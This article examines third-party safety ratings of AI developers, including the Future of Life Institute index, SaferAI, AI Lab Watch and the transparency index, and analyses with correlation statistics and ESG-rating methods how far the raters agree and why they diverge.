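# Safety ratings of AI developers: do the raters agree, and do their ratings predict incidents?

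## Who rates AI developers on safety, and how a rating is made

A safety rating of an AI developer is a third party's published judgement of how well the company manages the risks of its systems. It may be a letter grade, a percentage or a verdict. Such ratings date from about 2023, and most raters are non-profits or university groups. The ratings cover the companies behind the best-known general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they assess quite different things. One non-profit assesses only the company's written safety policy. A university team counts how many of 100 items of information the company discloses. A panel made up mostly of professors grades companies on topics ranging from whistleblower protection to military contracts.

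Anyone who chooses between AI developers, or supervises them, will want to know whether the raters agree and whether developers with good ratings go on to have fewer incidents, meaning events in which their systems cause or nearly cause harm. A hospital group buying a chatbot can't inspect the developer's training runs or security team, and often the official who oversees the developer can't either, so a published rating is tempting. But if the raters disagree, the buyer's choice of rater may determine which supplier it picks. Even if the raters agree perfectly, they could all be rating something that has little to do with harm.

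### What counts as a safety rating

A safety rating assesses a company, but many published safety scores assess models, sometimes under similar names. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" on 1 December 2026, five months after the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the two have little in common beyond the name. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses five sets of test requests to measure how often each model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones of the same type. The score is an average of the two rates, with extra weight on refusals. Without the second rate, a model that refused everything would come top. This is a benchmark, a standard test that anyone can run on a model. The score does not take into account whether the developer has a plan for dangerous capabilities,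 or who inside the company can stop a release. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026), published a day later, describes a tracker that also leaves these out. It compares how models behave as autonomous agents, and models with openly downloadable weights came out worst.

Benchmark results can still be part of a rating. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives its reviewers results from several benchmarks, and the reviewers weigh them alongside policies, test reports and press investigations.

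An audit differs from a rating mainly in access. An auditor goes inside the company and checks its records and practices against a standard, while raters mostly rely on what the company publishes. The Future of Life Institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Audits of AI developers may soon be common in the United States. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A certificate confirms that its holder met a stated requirement. None of the ratings covered here does that, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned its business readers that the institute's scores do not certify how safely any model performs in production.

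### From attribute to total

To build a rating, the rater first decides what to judge. These are the attributes, for example how well a company guards against the theft of its models. Most attributes are invisible from outside, so the rater picks indicators, observable things that stand in for them: a published policy, a test result, a contract with an outside evaluator. Each indicator gets a score and a weight, which is how much it counts in the total. If the scores are s₁, s₂ and so on, and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on add up to 1, the total is w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … 

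AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, shows how it calculates its ratings. The July 2025 version has seven categories, listed here with their weights and Anthropic's scores: risk assessment (weight 27%, score 44%); prevention of scheming, meaning a model covertly working against its developer (21%, 3%); support for safety research (14%, 68%); prevention of misuse (12%, 12%); preparation for extreme security (12%, 3%); sharing of information about risks (8%, 35%); and planning (6%, 14%). Anthropic's weighted average is 27.5%, which the scorecard displays as 27%. Google DeepMind came second with 21%.

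Nearly four fifths of Anthropic's total score comes from risk assessment and safety research. Google DeepMind scored higher than Anthropic on scheming, security and planning, so a reader who cares mostly about those three would rank it above Anthropic, despite its lower total.

It is also unclear what 27% is a percentage of. Stein-Perlman wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, which announced the site, that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than any existing substitute. A reader asked him what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean. That seems a fair question for any rater, and some have better answers than others. AI Lab Watch is no longer current; the Future of Life Institute dates its last update to September 2025.

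### Raters of overall conduct

The Future of Life Institute publishes the broadest rating. The Summer 2026 edition rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, most of it public, and sent every company a 35-question survey, which five answered. They sorted the evidence into grading sheets for seven reviewers, most of them professors of computer science or related fields.

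Each reviewer then gave letter grades in the domains closest to their own expertise. The sheets described absolute standards for each grade, but each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute converted the letters to numbers (an A is 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F zero, with steps of about 0.3 for plus and minus), averaged the reviewers' scores within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores.

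That last step implicitly gives indicators different weights. The safety frameworks domain has four indicators and the information sharing domain has ten, but each domain counts for a sixth of the total. If a reviewer treats all indicators within a domain equally, each framework indicator is worth about 4% of the overall score and each information-sharing indicator less than 2%.

The table gives the overall results, with scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), alongside.

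| Developer | Grade, Summer 2026 | Score, Summer 2026 | Score, Winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – |

Letter grades exaggerate some small differences. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03, but its grade dropped from C+ to C because a C+ starts at 2.3. When all seven reviewers grade a domain, one reviewer who lowers a company's grade by a full letter lowers its overall score by 0.024. The effect is larger when fewer reviewers grade the domain. Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the institute added two indicators, so a change of 0.03 is hardly evidence that OpenAI did anything differently. These changes are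 less likely to explain xAI's fall of 0.52.

A ranking without scores would be even worse. It would put Z.ai above Alibaba Cloud without showing that their scores differ by only 0.01, and Anthropic first without showing that its grade was a C+. A company's rank also depends on how other companies' scores change. Meta's score improved and it rose from sixth to fourth, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below that.

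The index's biggest weakness, which the institute admits, is that companies control what they disclose, so reviewers often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that keeps quiet about good ones. The index also omits some important matters, such as spending on the security of model weights, because companies so rarely make this information public. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can see the average but not how far the seven reviewers disagreed.

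### Raters of promises and of disclosure

SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, rates only safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The scale has seven steps from 0 to 100%, each defined in words. A score of 25%, for example, means that the framework addresses the criterion partially, with sparse detail. Firm commitments such as "we will" score higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

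The percentages therefore have a defined meaning, though the line between "partially" and "moderately" addressed is debatable. Totals ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can check any of them. They also disclosed that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. This is an obvious conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove the score wrong.

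Large companies publish more than small ones, so a rater who credits every research paper and technical report will tend to favour them. Comparing one policy per company avoids this, but the score then covers only what a company has written down. As Stelling and colleagues say, their criteria test whether a commitment is present, and a company could earn a high mark for defining capability thresholds that are far too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company may also fail to keep its written commitments. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, after this study.

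The Seoul Commitment Tracker, by the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025), rates companies on whether they kept one promise. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies pledged to publish policies for evaluating severe risks, with red lines, by February 2025. When the deadline came, the group gave each company a letter grade. The highest was a B-, for Anthropic, and six companies got an F. Ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled the pledge in full. A tracker like this has a clear standard because the companies wrote the promise themselves, but it is of little use for judging risks that the promise left out.

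The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, is a borderline safety rating. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Some indicators bear directly on safety, such as disclosure of risk thresholds, outside testers and whistleblower protections. Others concern the water used in training, the cost of the model or data workers' pay. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, but more than half of the indicators were new and several old ones had become stricter.

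Seven of the thirteen companies wrote their own reports for the index. For the other six, the team searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Every company could then respond to its draft score, and the responses raised the average score by nearly ten points. The index measures openness, as intended, and openness is useful for judging risk, but a company gets its point for disclosing a risk threshold whether the threshold is strict or lax.

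These raters also use one another's work. For its domain on safety frameworks, the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence that SaferAI supplied. For another domain, it draws on AI Lab Watch's list of published safety research. The institute's own reviewers do all the grading, but raters who start from the same evidence will share any errors in it, so we should expect some agreement between them even if neither is right.

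### Reliability and validity

How useful a rating is depends on its reliability and validity. Reliability is whether another rater, or the same one on another day, would give the same score. Validity is whether the score tracks the risk it is meant to measure.

A rating can be reliable without predicting incidents. Suppose two raters judge three developers by the length of their safety frameworks. Both count 60 pages for firm A, 30 for firm B and 10 for firm C, so they agree exactly, and anyone who repeats the count will agree with them. Over the next year, with equal use of their products, A has nine incidents, B has two and C has five. A buyer who relied on the page count would have chosen A, the firm with the most incidents.

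The firms are invented, but the pattern is a real hazard, because the indicators that raters can score most consistently tend to be those least directly related to the risk. Checking whether a company has published a document takes little judgement, but assessing whether the measures in it would work takes a great deal. For the transparency index, two team members separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, and Wan and colleagues report that they agreed on 89.4%. This is good agreement, but some of it could be due to chance. The average score before the companies replied was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree on about 57% of the pairs. Both scorers also worked for the same team and used the same criteria, so the figure doesn't show whether a different organisation would have reached the same conclusions. It is evidence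 that the scoring is reliable, but not that companies with more points are safer.

Nobody outside the Future of Life Institute can do even this calculation for its grades, because the individual grades are confidential. An average over several reviewers should be steadier than one reviewer's grade because some of their personal quirks cancel out, but errors in the grading sheets will remain because all the reviewers read the same sheets.

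Low reliability also limits validity. In standard measurement theory, if two equally good raters make independent errors and their scores correlate at r, each rater's scores can correlate with the true level of risk at no more than the square root of r. This maximum is 0.8 when r is 0.64 and 0.5 when r is 0.25. High agreement raises the maximum, but the ratings' actual correlation with risk may still be low.

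Validity is much harder to check, because nobody can observe a developer's true level of risk, only what happens afterwards. A rating has predictive validity if scores fixed at one date forecast later outcomes, such as the number of incidents in the following year. This order matters especially for the Future of Life Institute's index, which has counted past incidents among its indicators since Summer 2026. If a low grade partly reflects last year's incidents, it can't be counted as a prediction of them.

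## What it means for raters to agree, and how far they do

Raters can agree on the order of developers but disagree on the level of their scores and on which developers are acceptable. Suppose one rater gives three developers 80, 70 and 60 out of 100, and another gives them 50, 40 and 30. The raters agree on the order and on the gaps between developers, but the second rater scores every developer 30 points lower. If a hospital group buys only from developers that score at least 60, it can buy from all three using the first rater's scores and from none using the second's.

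A buyer with a minimum standard needs raters to agree on which developers meet it, but not on how those developers rank. An inspector deciding whom to visit first needs them to agree on the ranking. Anyone asking whether the industry as a whole is safe enough needs them to agree on how safe developers are, and ratings are hardest to compare on this. Anthropic has a C+ from the Future of Life Institute, 34% from SaferAI and 27% from AI Lab Watch, and nobody has worked out how to convert between these scales. Matching scores can also mislead. Stelling and colleagues point out that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while they themselves gave 20% and 21%. Google DeepMind's two scores match by coincidence, since one is for a single policy document and the other is an average over seven categories of practice.

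Agreement on which companies are acceptable is not much easier to judge, because most raters set no pass mark. In Summer 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave an F to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which suggests that it found them unacceptable. SaferAI has no equivalent grade, and its 16% for xAI is only two points below the median. A buyer who required 50% would reject all twelve companies that SaferAI rated. Stelling and colleagues calculate that even a hypothetical company that copied the best commitment of any peer on every criterion would score only 51%. The order of companies is the easiest thing to compare, because ranks need no conversion between letters, percentages and points.

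### Three statistics

Pearson's correlation, r, measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line. If x and y are the two scores that a firm receives, and x̄ and ȳ are the raters' averages over all the firms, then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result is 1 if the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Subtracting each rater's average removes any difference between the averages, so the two raters in the example have an r of 1 even though their scores are 30 points apart on every firm.

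Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same idea to ranks. With n firms and no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a firm's two ranks. This suits AI ratings because it needs no common scale. The drawback is that all neighbours count alike. In the Summer 2026 index, swapping Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which are 0.01 apart, would change ρ exactly as much as swapping Google DeepMind and Meta, which are 0.69 apart.

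Krippendorff's alpha takes in the level as well, and it works for any number of raters at once:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

For numerical scores, Dₒ is the average squared difference between two scores for the same firm, and Dₑ is the average squared difference between any two scores in the table. Perfect agreement gives an α of 1, and an α of 0 means that two raters' scores for one firm are no closer than two scores picked at random. In the example Dₒ is 30², or 900, and Dₑ is 700, so α is −0.29. The raters therefore agree less than they would by chance, even though both correlations are perfect.

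### What ESG and credit raters achieve

ESG ratings are the obvious comparison, since they are also third-party judgements of something broad and loosely defined. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared six prominent ESG raters on the 924 firms that all six covered. Pearson correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was lower for each component, at 0.53 for environmental conduct, 0.42 for social conduct and 0.30 for governance. Governance is probably the component closest to what raters of AI developers judge.

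Krippendorff's alpha for the six ESG raters was 0.55. Krippendorff recommends values above 0.8 and treats 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions, so the raters fall well short. Their alpha is close to their average correlation because Berg and colleagues first rescaled all six sets of scores to the same average and spread, which removes differences in how high each rater scores overall.

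If scores follow bell curves, two raters who correlate at 0.54 will rank about a third of all pairs of firms in opposite orders. At the 0.99 correlation that Berg and colleagues report for credit ratings, two raters would disagree on the order of fewer than one pair in twenty. Credit raters have the advantage of judging one fairly well-defined thing, the chance of default, from accounts that follow mature standards.

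### The AI raters compared

No published study has comparable figures for AI raters, but the raters' own tables allow a rough calculation. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. SaferAI ranks them Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (16%). The institute's Winter 2025 edition ranks them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. The two agree on Anthropic and OpenAI, differ by one rank on Google DeepMind and xAI, and differ by two on Meta, which gives a Spearman's ρ of 0.7. By the Summer 2026 edition Meta had overtaken xAI, which raises ρ to 0.9. Pearson's r, which uses the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.83 for Winter 2025 and 0.87 for Summer 2026.

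The transparency index shares more firms with the institute's ratings, with seven that also appear in the Winter 2025 edition. Wan and colleagues rank them in the order Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba and xAI. The squared differences in rank add up to 16, mostly because xAI is fourth in the institute's ranking and last in the transparency index, and ρ is 0.71. The table gives these results and three others.

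| Ratings compared | Firms in common | Spearman's ρ | Pairs of firms in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 5 | 0.70 | 2 of 10 |
| SaferAI and AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 5 | 0.90 | 1 of 10 |
| Transparency index and AI Safety Index, Winter 2025 | 7 | 0.71 | 5 of 21 |
| Transparency index and AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | 8 | 0.79 | 5 of 28 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 | 4 of 15 |

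There are good reasons to be cautious about the figures, but they suggest that AI raters agree with each other at least as much as ESG raters do, and much less than credit raters do.

### Few firms and one wide gap

With only five firms, small differences in score can change ρ a lot. SaferAI's scores are the same in the first two rows of the table, so the whole rise from 0.7 to 0.9 comes from Meta and xAI changing places in the institute's index. Meta was 0.07 of a grade point behind xAI in Winter 2025, and ρ would already have been 0.9 if Meta had scored 0.08 more. SaferAI's order would also have matched the Summer 2026 index exactly if it had given Google DeepMind two more percentage points.

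Stelling and colleagues scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026. The higher figure of 0.9 therefore comes from comparing SaferAI's scores with the edition further from them in time, after at least one of the policies had changed. This makes it poor evidence that agreement is growing.

With so few firms, high correlations can easily arise by chance. Five firms can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of those would have a correlation of 0.7 or higher with SaferAI's order, including five that would reach 0.9. For seven firms, a random order reaches 0.71 only about 4% of the time, but the correlation of 0.71 depends heavily on which firms are included. It would be 0.89 without xAI and 0.54 without Anthropic. By comparison, a correlation of 0.54 measured on 924 firms has a margin of error of about 0.05 either way.

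Agreeing more than random rankings would is too easy a test, because anyone who follows the industry would expect Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to beat DeepSeek and Alibaba on published safety work. The Future of Life Institute also remarked on the gap. In its Winter 2025 ratings, the third-ranked firm scored 2.08, while the five firms from fourth place down scored between 1.17 and 0.98. A fairer test is how much the raters agree beyond identifying the same leaders.

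Across the seven firms, ρ between the transparency index and the Winter 2025 edition is 0.71, and agreement on which three firms lead accounts for all of it. If two raters agreed on the top three but ordered the firms at random within that group and within the other four, the squared differences in rank would add up to 14 on average, which gives a ρ of 0.75. Among the other four firms alone (xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba), ρ is −0.4.

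The comparison between SaferAI and the transparency index has a similar weakness. Both put Anthropic first and xAI last of the six firms they share, but on the four in between (OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon), ρ is −0.6. The negative correlations show that the fairly high correlations across all shared firms are almost no evidence of agreement about the firms in the middle and at the bottom. They don't show that the raters systematically contradict each other, because correlations on three or four firms are nearly worthless as estimates.

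A buyer choosing between Anthropic and xAI will get the same answer from every rater in the table, but the answer for Meta and xAI depends on the rater and even on the edition.

Two raters are hard to expect to agree closely when even one rater's ranking changes between editions. Between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its Winter 2025 edition, ρ was 0.96 for the seven firms in both. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, seven months apart, it was 0.79 for eight firms. The top three kept their places throughout, but ρ was only 0.1 among the other five, so their winter order was almost no guide to their summer order. Some of this reflects real change, such as Meta's fuller safety framework, but some is surely noise, since the firms started so close together and the panel lost two of its eight reviewers and gained one.

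Rankings in the transparency index have changed even more. Wan and colleagues report that, among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. The rank correlation between the two years is −0.66. Companies changed what they disclosed, but the team also rewrote most of the indicators.

### Firms that drop out of the comparison

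A correlation between two raters covers only the firms that both have rated, and these are not a random selection. The Future of Life Institute picks companies mainly by how capable their models are, with some attention to region. SaferAI rates companies that have published a safety framework, so several of the institute's lowest-ranked companies have no SaferAI score. It is defensible either to leave these companies out or to count each as a zero. Counting them as zeros raises the correlation from 0.7 to 0.81 for Winter 2025 and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.85 for Summer 2026.

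IBM is the most striking absentee from the twelve companies that *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists as having published a safety framework. The list notes instead that IBM had summarised its existing AI governance. IBM is absent although it had signed the Seoul pledge and scored 95 on the transparency index, more than 20 points ahead of the second-placed company, disclosing six items there that no other company did. Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute rates IBM, so it affects none of the correlations in the table.

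Adding a single company could change the correlation a great deal. If the institute had included IBM in its Winter 2025 edition and the reviewers had placed it fourth, the correlation with the transparency index would have fallen from 0.71 to 0.67. If they had placed it last, the correlation would have fallen to 0.14.

IBM's high score is consistent with its missing framework. It earned its 95 largely by disclosing things such as its data sources and the computing power it used, while the Seoul pledge concerned a policy for severe risks. The 95 is useful to a bank that needs to know where a model's training data came from, but someone worried about a model that helps to make weapons learns very little from it. Stelling and colleagues likewise regard their differences with other raters as complementary, because each measures something different. Low agreement between such ratings doesn't prove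 that either is inaccurate, but it does mean that calling them all "safety ratings" can mislead people.

### Shared evidence

The raters largely did not reach their scores separately, so high agreement between them would be less reassuring. The Future of Life Institute borrows from both SaferAI and AI Lab Watch, and all the raters read the same company documents.

Besides borrowing material, the ratings all depend to some extent on whether a company has published a safety framework. This determines whether SaferAI rates the company, and the Seoul tracker measures little else. In the AI Safety Index it affects a whole domain and counts again under information sharing, which has an indicator for the Seoul pledge. The transparency index awards a point for disclosing risk thresholds, which companies usually do in a framework. If frameworks had no effect on how companies behave, all these ratings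 would be wrong in the same direction and would still agree.

Willingness to answer questionnaires may be another common factor. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not complete the Future of Life Institute's survey for Summer 2026, and survey engagement is itself one of the indicators. Three of the four received an F and the other a D-. Stanford CRFM's web page *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists the same four among the six companies whose reports the index team had to compile itself. Wan and colleagues found that companies which prepared their own reports scored considerably higher. A company that answers surveys may also be more careful with its models, or it may just employ more policy staff. The ratings cannot distinguish between these explanations, and if the second is right, both raters would mistake staffing for care.

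Raters can disagree even when they share evidence. The institute's reviewers used SaferAI's indicators and evidence but gave Google DeepMind's framework a C and Meta's a C-, whereas SaferAI scores Meta one point higher than Google DeepMind. But sharing evidence generally raises agreement without making any rater more accurate, and we can calculate the increase with a little algebra.

Treat each score as the developer's true safety plus an error. Let V be the variance of true safety across firms (the average squared distance from the mean), let σ² be the variance of each rater's errors, and let c be the correlation between two raters' errors. If the errors are unrelated to true safety, the two raters' scores correlate at

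(V + cσ²) / (V + σ²)

Suppose the variance in true safety, V, equals the variance of each rater's errors, σ². If the errors are independent between raters, the raters' scores will correlate at 0.5. If the errors correlate at 0.6, the scores will correlate at 0.8, but each rater's scores will still correlate with true safety at 0.71, the same as with independent errors. If V were zero, so that the scores contained only these correlated errors, they would still correlate at 0.6.

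So we can't safely infer accuracy from agreement. The square-root limit on a rater's correlation with true risk holds only if errors are independent. When raters share errors, the formula gives a limit that is far too high, such as 0.89 in the second case above.

### Combining ratings that disagree

A natural response to all this is to average the raters and hope that their errors cancel out. How well this works depends again on c. Adding up k ratings gives a total whose error variance has k terms of σ², one for each rater, and k(k − 1) terms of cσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the error variance of the average:

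σ²(1 + (k − 1)c) / k

With four raters and independent errors, the error variance of the average is 0.25σ², three quarters less than that of a single rater. If the correlation c between raters' errors is 0.6, the variance is 0.7σ², so averaging removes less than a third of it, and four raters reduce error only as much as about 1.4 independent ones would. Nobody has measured c for AI raters, and 0.6 is only an illustration, but a value near zero would be surprising given how much evidence the raters share.

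*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) uses a more sophisticated method and argues that ESG ratings are worth keeping even though they disagree. It also treats each score as a mixture of true performance and noise. The noise makes a score's relation to any outcome look weaker than it is. If 60% of the variance in a score is noise, a regression will find a slope only 40% as steep as the true one.

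Berg and colleagues correct for this in two stages. First they predict one rater's score from the scores of up to seven other raters. The prediction contains only what that rater has in common with the others, which removes the errors specific to that rater. Then they use the predicted score in the regression in place of the original. With stock returns as the outcome, the coefficients more than doubled and became statistically significant. They concluded that more than 60% of the scores was noise, but that the scores clearly contained a signal. A noise share of 60% implies that the corrected slope should be 2.5 times the original, which is consistent with the increase they found.

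This is a strong argument that ratings can be useful despite a correlation of 0.54, but it requires that the raters' errors be unrelated and that the other ratings be related to the outcome only through true performance. If the raters share errors, the first-stage prediction keeps the shared part, so the correction is too small. If noise makes up 60% of the variance in each rater's scores and the errors correlate at 0.6, the corrected slope would be 53% of the true one, barely better than the 40% from the uncorrected score.

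Even if the condition holds, the method cannot yet be used for AI developers, because it needs an outcome to predict and far more firms than the five to eight that any two raters share. One could still put the ratings on a common scale and average them, using the formula above to help choose which ones to include. Averaging two raters with independent errors reduces the error variance to 0.5σ², but if the errors correlate at 0.6, no number of raters can bring it below 0.6σ². A buyer who already has SaferAI's score would therefore probably gain more from one source with different evidence, such as tests of the models or interviews with former staff, than from several more raters who read the same policy documents. The new source must still be relevant to the same risk, which a test of chatbot refusals may not be.

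## Why raters disagree: what they count, how they measure it and how they weight it

Two raters may give the same developer different scores because they judge different attributes, which is called scope divergence. For example, one may count military contracts while the other ignores them. Raters may also judge the same attribute by different indicators or read the same evidence differently, both of which are measurement divergence. Or they may agree about each attribute but weight the attributes differently in the total, which is weight divergence.

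A buyer can deal with differences in scope by choosing a rater that covers the risks it worries about. It can deal with differences in weighting by applying its own weights, if the rater publishes its category scores. Differences in measurement are harder to deal with, because the raters disagree about what the developer is like.

*Do Ratings of Firms Converge?* (Chatterji, Durand and colleagues, 2016) compared six raters of corporate social responsibility. Agreement was low even after adjusting for differences in how the raters defined responsibility, so those differences could not fully explain the disagreement. But the study had only a small subset of the indicators behind the ratings. As Berg and colleagues point out, it therefore could not show how much of the disagreement came from what the raters chose to judge and how much from the way they judged it. Berg and colleagues measured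 both, using the complete set of 709 indicators from the six ESG raters they studied.

### Splitting the gap between two ratings

ESG raters structure their ratings too differently for anyone to compare their scores indicator by indicator. One of the six raters has 38 indicators and another has 282. To compare them, Berg and colleagues sorted the six raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two raters had indicators for the same attribute. The water category has eleven indicators, including one for water recycling and another for discharges into water. An indicator that only one rater used became its own category.

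Next they calculated a score for each firm in each category, separately for each rater. If a rater has n indicators in the category, with values I₁ to Iₙ, the category score is their average:

C = (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

They rescaled these scores so that the average firm has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Then they estimated each rater's weights by regression, looking for the weights, none of them negative, that best reproduced the rater's published totals R:

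R = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + … + error

The weights account for 79% to 99% of the variation in the totals, depending on the rater, and neural networks did markedly better only for MSCI. The last step depends on a good fit because it treats every rating as a weighted sum.

That step compares two raters at a time. For any category, let A and B be the two raters' scores for a firm, and a and b their weights. In the formulas that Berg and colleagues set out in the 2020 version of their paper, put here in simpler notation, the gap between the firm's two totals is the sum of three terms:

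scope = Σ aA − Σ bB, over the categories that only one of the raters covers

measurement = Σ w(A − B), over the categories that both cover

weight = Σ (a − w)A − Σ (b − w)B, over the categories that both cover

Here w is a single set of weights fitted to both raters at once. The measurement term is the gap that would remain if both raters covered the same categories and weighted them identically. The weight term is the remainder.

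Suppose two raters give an invented AI developer the following scores, where 0 is an average developer.

| Category | Rater A's score | Rater A's weight | Rater B's score | Rater B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Model testing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Military use | −1.0 | 0.2 | – | – |
| Data disclosure | – | – | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Rater A's total is 0.45 and rater B's is 0.30, a gap of only 0.15. The shared weight for each common category is the midpoint, 0.4. The measurement term is then 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, all of it from the safety framework. The scope term is −0.2 − 0.2, or −0.4, because A marks the developer down for military work and B marks it up for disclosing data. The weight term is −0.05. The totals are close because large differences in scope and in how the raters score the framework happen to mostly cancel out. A buyer who saw only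 the totals would think that the raters held the same view of this developer.

In Berg and colleagues' own example, the three differences all widen the gap between the raters instead. The rater now called Refinitiv gave Barrick Gold, a mining company, a score of 0.52, while KLD gave it −1.10. Measurement accounts for 0.77 of the gap of about 1.6, weight for 0.42 and scope for 0.41. About a third of the total gap comes from one category, executive pay, in which KLD scored the company much lower.

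### What the split shows for ESG ratings

Berg and colleagues calculate how much each of three terms, scope, measurement and weight, contributes to the variance of the gap across all 924 firms. The gap is the sum of these terms, so its variance equals the sum of their covariances with the gap. Each term's share is its covariance divided by the variance. On average, measurement accounts for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%, but the shares vary widely between pairs of raters.

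| Raters compared | Scope | Measurement | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| Average of the ten pairs without MSCI | 23% | 67% | 10% |

KLD and MSCI belong to the same company and probably work from similar data, so their measurements are similar and they differ mainly in what they cover. MSCI also scores how relevant an issue is to a particular firm, which no other rater does. Leaving out MSCI, as in the last row, reduces scope's share of the divergence to less than a quarter and raises measurement's share to two thirds.

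The split between scope and measurement depends on how indicators are grouped into categories. If Berg and colleagues had grouped only identical indicators, all the divergence would have counted as scope, because the raters have no identical indicators. With broader categories, more of it counts as measurement. The measurement share rose to 60% under an alternative scheme of 26 categories from an accounting standards body. Under a regression-based method, scope was as important as measurement. In data from 2017, which excluded KLD, measurement again came first. The exact division between scope and measurement is therefore uncertain, but weight played a small role in every check.

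Differences in weight can still matter to an individual firm. In the 2020 version, they moved a firm's rating by 0.34 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. They add little to the overall divergence because they often offset the other two.

### The rater effect

Some of the measurement divergence follows a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. A firm that gets a high score from a rater in one category tends to get high scores from that rater in the others, even where other raters disagree. Knowing only the firm explains 22% of the variation in category scores. Adding the category raises this to 47%, and adding which rater judged the firm raises it to 62%. They estimate the rater effect as this last increase of 15 percentage points.

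The usual explanation is a halo effect, in which an analyst who judges everything about a firm may let a good general impression raise its score in each category. Berg and colleagues offer this only as a possibility. They learned of another from S&P Global, which is that some raters don't give a good score on an indicator if the firm left the corresponding question unanswered, whatever its actual performance. A firm that skips a questionnaire then loses points in every category the questionnaire covers.

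A rater effect can also come from applying a rule consistently, without bias for or against any firm. For example, a developer that tends to write "we may" rather than "we will" loses marks with SaferAI in many categories, even if SaferAI's staff have no opinion of the company.

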